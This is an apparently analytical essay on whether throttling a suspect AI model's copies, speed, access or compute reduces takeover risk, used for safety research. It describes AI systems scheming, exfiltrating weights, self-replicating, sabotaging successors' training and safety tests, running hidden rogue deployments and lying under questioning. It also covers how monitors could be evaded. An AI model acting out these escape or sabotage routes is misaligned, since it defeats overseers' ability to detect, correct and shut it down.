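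A few thousand human-level AIs with no special advantages would be like a few thousand skilled remote workers with bad intentions, which is serious but probably not a threat to civilisation. The critique makes them a threat on that scale by supposing that a government gives them protection and equipment, which replaces one scarce resource with another. The number of copies is therefore central to Karnofsky's argument when human-level AIs have to win by themselves, but matters much less when a state already protects them. In the second case, a company would gain little by halving its copies and should look at who has been granting access.

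### Speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could outperform humanity. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter.

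A developer can slow a model down or run fewer copies of it, but has no comparable way to reduce its quality, apart from crude measures such as shortening the context window or swapping in a weaker model. Any threshold for copies or speed therefore applies only to a model of a given quality. Bostrom also expected that each kind of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, in which case limiting one of them mainly delays it.

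Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, estimated both copies and speed in his 2023 forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like*. His median guess was that a leading model in 2030 would think five times as fast as a person, assuming a person thinks at 380 words a minute. He estimated that its developer would have enough computing power for its copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, the copies would finish that work in 2.4 months.

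The forecast also describes how a developer can exchange copies for speed. For any number k, it can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times faster. With k at 5, a single copy running 25 times faster takes the place of 125 copies, and total output falls to a fifth. (Steinhardt applies this rule wrongly in one example, where he gets 360,000 agents at 125 times human speed. His own rule gives 14,400.)

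A company that limits only the number of copies can make some plans more dangerous. Suppose it cuts from 1,000 copies to 8 but leaves the same chips running, and its engineers use the spare capacity to run each remaining copy 25 times faster. The deployment still does a fifth of its former work, and a plan whose steps must follow one another speeds up by the same factor of 25. A limit on the number of chips, or on both total tokens and tokens per copy, would avoid this.

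In a companion piece, Steinhardt told four stories about how such a model could cause a catastrophe. In one, a user asks a model to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. The model comes to pursue information above everything else. It breaks into small data centres or personal computers, runs thousands of copies of itself, and does 50 years of thinking in a week.

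The 50 years come from adding copies together rather than from speed. Steinhardt was aiming at hardware that performs 10^18 operations per second, which is enough to run 2,500 copies at human speed, and 2,500 copies working for a week do 48 years of work. They can replace one person working for 48 years only if the job can be divided among them. Searching software for flaws divides well, but gaining somebody's trust doesn't, and neither does an experiment that depends on the result of the last one.

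Steinhardt asked people who build and secure computer systems about the scenario, and their answers come closer than anything in Karnofsky's essay to supporting the claim that a dangerous plan needs some minimum scale. The systems engineers thought that running a large model across hijacked consumer machines would be about a thousand times less efficient. It might also take a second or more per token, whereas Steinhardt assumes that a human manages four tokens a second. That loss of efficiency would reduce his 2,500 copies to two or three. The engineers found smaller data centres more plausible. One cloud company, CoreWeave, already had at least 3,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, nominally enough for about 8,700 copies at human speed.

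The plan in this story may well fail without enough specialised hardware, but the developer's throttle doesn't control that hardware. The plan starts with one copy serving one user. Each session is an independent attempt, so running fewer sessions would lower the risk at most in proportion, without the sudden drop expected under the threshold argument. To get a sudden drop, the developer would have to keep the copy from reaching other people's computers.

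Steinhardt put the chance that something like each scenario is possible at between 3 and 20 percent, and he thought humanity might well survive the one about physics.

### Access

The argument that a dangerous plan needs some minimum is strongest for access, because thinking can't replace everything else a plan requires. Steinhardt's forecast lists the cost of experiments among the main limits on what a huge digital workforce could do. He also guessed that a copy in 2030 would work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside direction. At five times human speed, it would need human attention every few hours, which could make it harder for the copy to hide a plan.

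In another of his stories, terrorists use a stolen model to design a virus. The two biologists he consulted thought his exact version was probably infeasible because the plotters couldn't test their work on people, but they considered some less ambitious versions more realistic. Throttling has no effect on a stolen model, but the biologists' doubt applies equally to a model acting for itself, which couldn't make up for the lack of human testing by running more copies.

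Plans that rely on money and physical production depend even more on the outside world. In Steinhardt's story about economic competition, which he considered one of the two most plausible, companies push their AI systems to be ever more ruthless in business. One system arranges research in robotics and manufacturing over months or years. It waits until hundreds of millions of households have bought its cheap robots, then uses them as an army. Every stage requires somebody's permission, since executives must delegate decisions to the system, investors must pay for factories, and customers must let the robots into their homes.

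Karnofsky's main scenario has a similar bottleneck, which is secure property. His AIs could lose most of their population if people attacked or shut down a few places where servers are concentrated. They therefore mostly behave well until they have what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers and factories out of human reach. They might get it through human allies who sign leases for them, or by deceiving the company that owns the servers. He thinks even a modest site could house a huge population, so their numbers could recover once they had one. A company guided by this scenario would worry less about how many copies it ran than about whether any of them could spend money, sign contracts or administer its servers.

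Restricting access is also more likely to reduce risk faster than usefulness than limiting copies or speed is. A model that writes code for its developer doesn't need to control a bank account or a factory, so withholding that control barely reduces its current usefulness and might stop a dangerous plan altogether. Ma and Forzani's objection, that an agent's useful privileges are the same ones it could misuse, applies more to privileges such as code execution and internet access, where restrictions make the model less useful immediately. It will also apply to money and factories if companies find that AI manages them well.

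The argument still has a gap, because a developer can take away only the access that it gives. A model that can talk to people can offer them money-making ideas, flatter them or frighten them, and some of those people have bank accounts and warehouses. Karnofsky lists all three methods. Neither author's stories show how often such attempts would fail, or how many conversations a model would need before one worked.

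### A company that suspects its own model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, applies these ideas to a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, which gives it the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any person.

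Those numbers describe what OpenBrain runs to speed up its research, not how many copies Agent-4 needs for its own purposes, which are to design a successor loyal to Agent-4 and to avoid being found out in the meantime. The company also wants a successor, so Agent-4's plan and its job are nearly the same activity. Halving the number of copies would slow both by about the same factor. Risk and usefulness would then have equal elasticities, and throttling would gain the company only time.

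The slowdown might also be smaller than it looks. Agent-3's enormous workforce makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only four times faster, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people but speed progress up only about 50 times, because the company lacks computing power for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, OpenBrain could remove a large share of the copies with little effect on its own progress or on Agent-4's secret project. A cap on the computing power available for experiments would slow both far more.

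AI 2027 describes a company, OpenBrain, that finds growing evidence that its model Agent-4 is working against it. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario has two endings from this point. In the one where OpenBrain slows down, it first locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share, while keeping all the copies running. The half a million instances then have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read.

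Isolating the copies throttles their access to one another, which limits their ability to act together. It serves the same purpose as reducing the number of participants below a threshold, but the company keeps all its workers. It succeeds in the story because researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work and get contradictory lies, which give the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Even so, the isolated copies all give the same excuse, that their research is too complicated for humans to follow. Ezaki and colleagues saw similar unplanned agreement in real models. Isolation can stop a plan that requires copies to agree on details, but not one in which each copy can work out the obvious move alone.

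A scenario is not evidence that the cut would work, and the authors say they do not recommend the slowdown ending as a roadmap. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) follows the same story with less convenient assumptions. OpenBrain's two strongest American competitors are only a month behind, and the company does not simply shut Agent-4 down once it has proof. A one-month lead leaves little time to investigate at reduced strength, and any throttle depends on the model being unable to undo it.

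### A threshold that falls

Even a company that knew the minimum a dangerous plan requires could not rely on that figure for long. A better model needs less work, and perhaps fewer copies, to carry out the same plan, so a throttle level that is safe for this year's model may not be safe for next year's.

Suppose a plan takes 100,000 hours of work by one copy at normal speed, and almost always fails unless the copies finish within 100 hours. The critical mass is then 1,000 copies. The company runs 250, so it has a fourfold margin. Suppose also that the required work halves every four months as the company upgrades the model.

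| Months since the throttle began | Work the plan needs (copy-hours) | Critical mass | Copies that keep a fourfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 500 | 125 |
| 8 | 25,000 | 250 | 62 |
| 12 | 12,500 | 125 | 31 |
| 24 | 1,563 | 16 | 4 |

After eight months, the 250 copies are exactly the critical mass, although the company hasn't relaxed its limits. In the race against discovery, with the same hourly hazard as before, the plan's chance of success rises from 6 to 50 percent over those eight months. A larger margin doesn't help much, because each doubling adds only four months. A company that started with 125 copies instead of 250 would stay below the critical mass for a year.

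The table's four-month halving time is borrowed from data on a different quantity, the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI 2027* cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for the growth of time horizons. On coding tasks, they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. When the time horizon doubles, the work needed for a dangerous plan could fall by far more than half if the plan was previously impossible at any scale, or stay about the same if the plan depends on a factory being built. The halving time could therefore be wrong by a lot in either direction, but a fixed limit will still eventually be too high to prevent the plan unless the required work stops falling.

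The company may lose less value than the last column shows. If the copy-hours needed for the model's ordinary work also halve every four months, 125 copies of the upgraded model can do what 250 copies did before. By cutting copies on this schedule, the company would keep its present output but give up growth. That is tolerable for a company with no competition, but a rival that kept all its copies would double its output every four months and have eight times the company's output after a year.

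Freezing the suspect model while the company investigates avoids much of this, since its weights no longer improve. The minimum it needs for a dangerous plan can still fall as engineers write better software around it, or as cheaper hardware lets the same chips run more copies. The minimum could also rise, because defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws in their software before an attacker does, and a plan that relied on those flaws would take more work. But the fixes only help on machines that receive them. When Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE institute examined 127 home routers in 2020, it found flaws in every one, and 46 had received no security update in the previous year.

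The minimum access a dangerous plan needs can fall without any change to the model or its software. A plan that needs a robot workforce cannot succeed in a world without one, but it becomes easier as other companies build robots, connect laboratories and factories to the internet, and let software agents sign contracts and move money. A developer that keeps its suspect model away from all of these still relies on that minimum staying high, and may not know how far other people have lowered it.

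## Arguments that a small remaining deployment is enough

The threshold argument fails if a dangerous plan can succeed with a smaller deployment than any worth running. This could happen in five main ways. One copy might get the weights out of the developer's control. A few copies might hold positions where small actions have large effects. The model might be so capable that the number of copies hardly matters. The model might have done the damage before throttling began. Or people and other AI systems might do the work that the removed copies would have done.

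Some of these arguments imply a risk floor, meaning that the danger lasts until the last copy stops. Others imply only a low threshold, which a company can stay below. For example, if a plan needs five copies, the company can run four. An extremely capable model would create a true floor, and so would some kinds of earlier work. A few copies in powerful positions create something close to a floor if the company cuts its least valuable jobs first. Escape and outside help have low thresholds, and restricting access can remove much of that danger.

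It is much easier to show that four copies could start something harmful than to show that they could start something nobody could stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates bounded loss of control, which can do great damage but which people can still contain, from strict loss of control, which is permanent and affects every country.

### Escape

A throttle works only on computers that the developer controls. If a copy exfiltrates the weights, meaning it sends them to computers elsewhere, the model can run there at whatever scale the new hardware allows. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) distinguishes exfiltration from sabotage and misuse inside a company because it ends the developer's control entirely. A company that had been running ten copies would then be no better off than one that had been running ten thousand, and switching off its own copies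 would no longer help.

In July 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed an influential threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation, which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) outlines. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's work from 2024, a model would have to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt to new obstacles. Copies that earned more or hid better would displace the rest, so the population could become harder to remove over time.

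METR's original framework did not require a model to be able to escape from its developer. It described what an AI could do once it was outside, when throttling no longer has any effect. The risk from escape is the chance that a model escapes multiplied by the chance that an escaped model causes a catastrophe, and throttling lowers only the first. If copies make independent attempts that rarely succeed, cutting from 1,000 copies to 100 lowers the chance of an escape by about 90 percent. One escaped copy is enough to create the risk, but an escape is far less likely with one copy deployed than with a thousand. Cutting the number of copies would fail to lower the risk much only if the copies would all succeed or fail together, or if any single copy would almost certainly succeed.

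Evidence is growing that models have some of the skills they would need to escape and replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that frontier agents have already tried to replicate themselves and exfiltrate their own weights in controlled tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* was more reassuring in August 2025. It put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and expected autonomous replication to require a horizon of weeks. But if horizons double every four months, as the 2026 paper says, a model would reach a horizon of two working weeks about 20 months after GPT-5, in spring 2027. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that task length is only part of the problem. In early 2026, agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating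 opponents, which an escaped model would need every day.

An escaped model would also need hardware, money and time. The largest models may not fit on a single rented machine with eight leading chips, and running one on hijacked home computers would be extremely inefficient, as the engineers Steinhardt consulted pointed out. At an assumed $20 an hour, one such machine costs about $175,000 a year, which a competent fraudster could afford. A thousand machines would cost $175 million, and spending on that scale is harder to hide. Cloud companies could also start checking their customers once they knew what to look for, though people disagree about how quickly they could close such a large rental market. The escaped model would also face defenders using newer models, unless it could train a successor.

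Escape can defeat a throttle only if a copy can reach the weights and a network, and the escaped model can earn more than it costs to run while people hunt for it. The company has the most control over what a copy can reach. Cutting access to the weights lowers the risk of escape much more reliably than cutting the number of copies, and most useful work doesn't require that access.

### A few copies in powerful positions

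An AI company may use its model to build the next one. A few copies doing that work could matter more than thousands answering customers' questions, because any change they make could pass to every copy of the successor. The throttle on the current model does not limit the successor, which the company may trust and run at full scale.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument. It comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The paper describes a hypothetical company that gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it harder work, more computing power and more freedom. Ethics reviews and attempts to change its goal then slow it down, and training rewards it for quietly working around them. It might alter its own training, sabotage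 safety research or make hidden copies of itself. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be running across the company and its partners.

That ending doesn't support the claim that a few copies are enough, since the company kept expanding the deployment throughout. The early stages are more relevant, because the model gains influence through its work on training before there are millions of copies. Apollo's follow-up report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), calls the danger a misalignment cycle. A misaligned model influences the training of its successor or sabotages the tests that would reveal a problem, and the more capable successor does the same to the next model. Nobody has observed a full cycle, and Apollo labels its diagram of the cycle as illustrative.

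How much throttling reduces risk depends on which jobs the company cuts. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies, of which 20 help to train and test the next model. If it goes down to 100 copies by cutting every kind of work equally, two of those 20 remain. But a sensible company drops its least valuable jobs first, and Stix and colleagues describe AI research as the scarcest and most valuable labour in these companies. All 20 copies would probably survive, so the company would give up 90 percent of its deployment without reducing this part of the risk. Throttling is attractive because usefulness declines gradually, but that depends on keeping the most valuable jobs, which in this case are also the most dangerous.

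The obvious remedy is to remove the suspect model from work on its successor, even if it keeps all its other jobs. The company would lose a lot of labour. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic was merging, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Outsiders would also struggle to check that the model had been removed, since *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public can see little of how companies use models internally.

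People review so few transcripts that a moderate throttle would not make human review much more thorough. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. For those 50 reviews to cover even 1 percent, Anthropic would have to cut the total to 5,000 a week, at most one ten-thousandth of its current level. The monitors choose which transcripts people see, so the reviews are better targeted than a random sample, but a company that halved its deployment still could not expect its staff to notice much more than before.

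The summary of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that companies increasingly delegate safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, but the paper's more cautious main text says that people still set the broad direction of research and control the most consequential approvals. A misaligned model would therefore have to influence its successor through work that people or other models will test, although the tests may be poor. Pistillo and colleagues cite recent evaluations that failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

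#### A rogue deployment inside the company

The copies in powerful positions might also start more copies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one highly robust.

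METR later said that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This is the best published reply to fears about a small remaining deployment, but it has limits. Any company could have left the exercise without public notice before approving the release of its private information, and METR admits it held back some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't central to its assessment. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion may already be out of date.

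Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used and who now works at METR, has described how a rogue deployment could lead to a takeover. She helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* she imagines a later group of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents gaining a foothold inside an AI company. New models arrive every few weeks, and the hidden agents recruit each one or interfere with its training. The newer models help to hide and expand the operation while the company hands over more of its research to AI. Eventually the hidden group controls the company's development of AI. To control a country, it would probably also need governments and armed forces to depend on the same systems. Cotra thinks a covert, lasting foothold may already be possible, and is quite likely to be possible within six months unless companies greatly improve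 their security.

Each stage of this path could fail. If it has five stages, each with an even chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the path succeeds about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, it succeeds about a third of the time. Success at one stage may raise the odds at the next, since a stronger model that joins the group makes the group harder to find.

Cotra's path also depends on scale, because she expects ordinary delegation to make the hidden agents hard to notice. A hidden group of 1,000 would add only about 3 percent to the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest platform and could easily go unnoticed. If Anthropic had throttled the platform to 1,000 agents, the same group would double the load. A throttle could therefore make a rogue deployment much easier to find, if the company also cuts the available computing power and checks what the remaining chips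 are doing. Cutting only the approved copies would leave spare chips for unapproved ones.

Throttling might also slow the arrival of new models, giving people more time to notice something wrong. Cotra agrees that much more time would help, but doubts that taking twice as long would make discovery likely. She would be right if the hidden group got better at hiding as quickly as investigators got better at searching. The company has to use the extra time for an investigation that could find a hidden deployment.

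### Quality in place of numbers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful case that an AI system's intelligence can make up for a small number of copies. They argue that a system far more intelligent than humanity would find ways to win that nobody could foresee. A novice playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. They oppose building such a system at all, so for them, deciding how many copies to run would come too late.

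The race against discovery shows what their argument would mean for throttling. In the earlier example, a plan needed 100,000 hours of work, and a thousand copies had an even chance of finishing it unnoticed. Suppose a much better model finds a plan that needs only 100 hours, with the same hourly chance of discovery. Ten copies would finish it in ten hours, with a 93 percent chance of going unnoticed, and a single copy would still have an even chance. Cutting the deployment from 1,000 copies to ten would barely reduce the risk. The risk would stay high for almost any deployment that was still useful, so in practice it would have a true floor.

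The argument depends on how little a brilliant plan could require. Even a perfect chess player can't win with only a king. A plan in the world may also require facts that nobody knows yet, whereas in chess all the relevant information is on the board, and some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is. In Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative story, the AI does its crucial early thinking on an enormous number of chips, so the story doesn't show that the same system could have succeeded after a severe throttle.

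Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one stage of a catastrophe doesn't establish the other stages. People live in many places and under very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or recover. Extreme intelligence might explain this, but then the conclusion depends on an ability that nobody has measured. METR found that agents were weak at strategy and stealth, which is evidence that the models of early 2026 lacked this ability.

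If a company suspects that a later model clearly exceeds its best people at science, persuasion and planning, it can't infer from those failures of weaker systems that ten copies are too few to be dangerous. But AI well below that level can also be dangerous. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* focuses on AI of roughly human ability, which could do severe damage if it held the right position. A company that dismisses superintelligence as remote still has to consider which jobs it gives its remaining copies.

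### Work the model has already done

Throttling limits what a model does next, but code it wrote earlier may still be running, people may still be following its advice, and accounts created for its use may still have their permissions. If the model was misaligned while the company trusted it, it may have taken its most dangerous action before anyone considered throttling it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Such an action can be dangerous even if nothing bad happens for months. The low estimate is some reassurance about work from mid-2025, when those models were current, but a company that now suspects a much stronger model has to assess the same risk in everything that model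 has produced.

Some of the work a model leaves behind can cause harm even when no copy is running. For example, a flaw in a power station's software would remain after the company switched the model off. Other work is dangerous only if a running copy can exploit it. A permission that lets an agent change the company's monitoring can't be used by the model if no copies are running, but it could be enough to let one remaining copy act. This second kind of danger creates a floor on risk that remains until the last copy stops.

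The choice between throttling and shutdown depends partly on whether the AI's earlier work, such as old code, can cause harm without a live copy. Suppose that full deployment carries a 4 percent risk, that 1 percentage point comes from earlier work, and that the other 3 points fall with the square of the throttle level. Halving the deployment lowers the total to about 1.75 percent. If the earlier work can cause harm by itself, going from half deployment to zero lowers the risk by only 0.75 points, to 1 percent. If the earlier work needs a live copy, shutdown removes the entire 1.75 percent. A company could easily overestimate the benefit of shutdown by assuming that it removes the risk from earlier work.

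Later models can also use what earlier ones left behind. Cotra recounts on the Dwarkesh Podcast that during the events at OpenAI in July 2026, agents based on a different model found an earlier group's message board and built on its work. Throttling only the first model would have left its notes available to the second.

Old work can't adapt, which is an important weakness. Engineers rewrite software, managers reconsider advice, and a company can revoke every permission given to the suspect model or its agents. Earlier work can lead to catastrophe only if it survives these changes and goes unnoticed in an audit. A company can make that unlikely by revoking permissions immediately and starting its review with the systems that protect the weights, train new models and monitor agents.

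But the audit may require a great deal of labour just when the company has given up much of its workforce. People would have to check code that AI wrote faster than they could read it, or rely on another model to check it. Cotra says her investigation relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to read the agents' transcripts. The investigators had no good protection against that model deliberately doing poor work or lying about what it found. An audit by a model from a different developer would probably be safer, though that model might still miss a hidden flaw.

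### Help from people and other AI systems

A throttled model might need only enough copies to make a plan, if it can get others to carry it out. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs recruit human allies for jobs that require a body or a legal identity. Cotra suggests that a hidden group of AIs unable to move its own weights outside the developer's systems could also get help from other AI systems, by setting up different models there, such as freely available ones, and instructing them. The developer's throttle would not affect those models.

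A company that throttles a suspect model might itself supply the remaining copies with help. When it reduces the model from 1,000 copies to ten, it will probably move some of the work to an older model that it trusts. If the suspect model is better at planning, managers may be tempted to keep the ten copies as supervisors and have the older model carry out their instructions. The suspect model could then still direct most of the work, despite a 99 percent cut in copies. The danger depends on whether the older model, or the people reading its output, would notice that the instructions served another purpose.

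People with authority inside the company could be more useful to a takeover than any number of AI workers. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers gaining unrestricted access to a new model and eventually using it to seize power. Their example involves human misuse as much as a model's own goals. If one executive can raise the limit again, throttling offers little protection against a model that has persuaded that executive, or against an executive who already wanted help seizing power.

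Recruiting people is slow, and anyone who hears about a plan might report it. A model could reduce that risk by giving people small tasks without explaining their purpose, but it would then have less control if something went wrong. Other AI systems may refuse, make mistakes or leave records. If freely available models can do all the difficult work, somebody else may be able to use them for the same plan, and throttling the suspect model would do little to change the overall risk. The suspect model matters most when it supplies something freely available models lack, such as better planning or access to the company's systems.

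A plan that relies on outside help therefore tends to have a low threshold. It may need only one copy, but that copy must reach its helpers, give them useful instructions and remain undiscovered while they work. A company can disrupt such a plan by limiting whom the copy can contact, keeping it out of supervisory roles and requiring several people to approve any increase in the throttle level. These restrictions reduce usefulness only slightly if the remaining copies do isolated technical tasks, but much more if the company kept them to manage other people's work.

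## Experiments that vary copies, computing budget and tools

The risk curves in the mathematical models used invented numbers. Experiments can replace some of these with measurements by varying how many attempts, tokens or agents a model gets and recording how well it does. Nobody can measure catastrophe this way, so researchers use stand-ins for danger, such as completing a simulated attack on a company's network, and for useful work, such as fixing a bug in real software. None of the experiments described here throttles one deployed system and measures both its danger and its usefulness, so comparing how fast the two fall mostly requires using results from separate experiments.

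Any two points on a measured curve give an average elasticity, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the results divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the dial settings. If a model solves 20 percent of a set of problems with ten attempts at each, and 40 percent with a hundred, its results double while the attempts rise tenfold. The elasticity is log 2 divided by log 10, or about 0.3. At that elasticity, halving the attempts reduces the number of solved problems by about 19 percent. The elasticities below are calculated this way from published results, but the papers don't report them.

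### Repeated attempts at one problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let models try the same problem up to 10,000 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. They used two sets of maths word problems, a set of formal proofs, a set of competitive programming problems and a set of real bug reports from GitHub. To save money, they allowed only 250 attempts at each bug report.

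On the bug reports, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02 percent of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Success rates generally rose smoothly with the number of attempts, without sudden jumps. But repetition only helps a model that has some chance of success on each attempt, and the Pythia models, an older family of small models, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

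The average elasticity is 0.23 for DeepSeek and 0.64 for Gemma-2B. A model that rarely succeeds loses more from a cut in attempts than one that often succeeds. All five problem sets represent useful work, but the same arithmetic would apply to a harmful task that a model could retry.

On any single problem, the independent-attempts formula applies, and the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially as the attempts add up. Results pooled over many problems improve far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to a small share of extremely hard problems. Imagine a set in which each attempt has a 10 percent chance on half the problems and a 0.01 percent chance on the rest. A hundred attempts solve nearly all of the first half and 1 percent of the second, and another hundred attempts add almost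 nothing. With a full spread of difficulties, each doubling picks up a few more problems, and the total keeps creeping upwards. The pooled success rate S after k attempts then follows

−log S = a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern appears when the distribution of success chances has enough weight close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow it in tests of harmful requests, because every request eventually succeeded and no hard ones were left over.

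A company that doesn't know how easily its model could cause a catastrophe has to average over the possibilities in the same way. In the earlier table's two cases of independent attempts, the expected number of successes at full deployment was 0.04 or 5. If the company gives the worse case a 10 percent chance, its overall risk is about 13.4 percent. Halving the copies lowers that only to 11.0 percent, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that success is easy. The company's uncertainty makes its estimated risk fall more slowly as it cuts deployment, even if the true risk falls faster.

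### Rare behaviour in large deployments

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how danger grows with the amount of use. A test of a thousand prompts can miss behaviour that shows up in a million, so they gave each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a model answering it produces a particular bad output. A prompt may look safe because it produces no bad output in ten tries, yet still produce one once in five hundred.

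Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a batch of prompts rises predictably with the size of the batch. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample and used it to predict the highest probability in a much larger one. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of their forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

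A second set of tests is closer to the case of a suspect model. The team generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that prepare a model for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option would help it gain power, stay online, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere. For each system prompt, they measured the probability that the model picked that option. They used a small sample of the prompts to forecast the highest probability, and their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the harder cases, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice.

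These experiments found no level of use below which bad behaviour disappears. If prompts arrive at random from the same pool, the chance of at least one bad output follows the independent-attempts formula, so halving the number of prompts can at most halve that chance. A company might reduce risk more by choosing which uses to drop, since a few prompts often account for much of the danger. That wouldn't always work, because in the tests of dangerous information the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was especially bad.

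Picking an answer on a questionnaire is also very different from carrying out a plan. Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in use resemble those in the test, and they didn't study people who adapt. A model that acts only when it detects a good opportunity would break the same assumption.

### The computing budget for each task

These experiments show the clearest threshold in the number of tokens an agent can use on one task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave agents far more tokens than public tests usually allow, let them submit answers repeatedly, and ran each task five times in each condition. When the text grew too long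 for a model to take in, the model summarised it and continued from the summary.

Five sets of tasks represent useful work. The table shows the average gain from raising the computing budget above the usual maximum in published tests.

| Tasks | Tokens per run | Average gain (percentage points) | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0 |
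| Work on real codebases (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Jobs at a computer's command line (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 0.08 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 0.09 |

All of these are small, so a company that halved the budget on any of them from the top of its range would lose very little. The maths figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The software figures also look flatter than they would over a wider range, because they start at budgets that are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts at 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. That is an elasticity of 0.1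 if AISI means a relative gain, or about 0.2 if it means percentage points.

Two sets of hacking tasks serve as the measure of danger. One contains 71 short exercises in which an agent must find hidden text by hacking software or cracking a code. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, the most they could use. The gains were gradual, and AISI found that around 8 percent of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the models together solved nearly every task, the elasticity between 10 million and 50 million tokens is about 0.05, no higher than for ordinary command-line work.

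The other is a single exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, ends with the theft of protected data, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave several models up to 100 million tokens and counted the steps they completed. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. The average kept rising as models used more tokens, but no model that AISI tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

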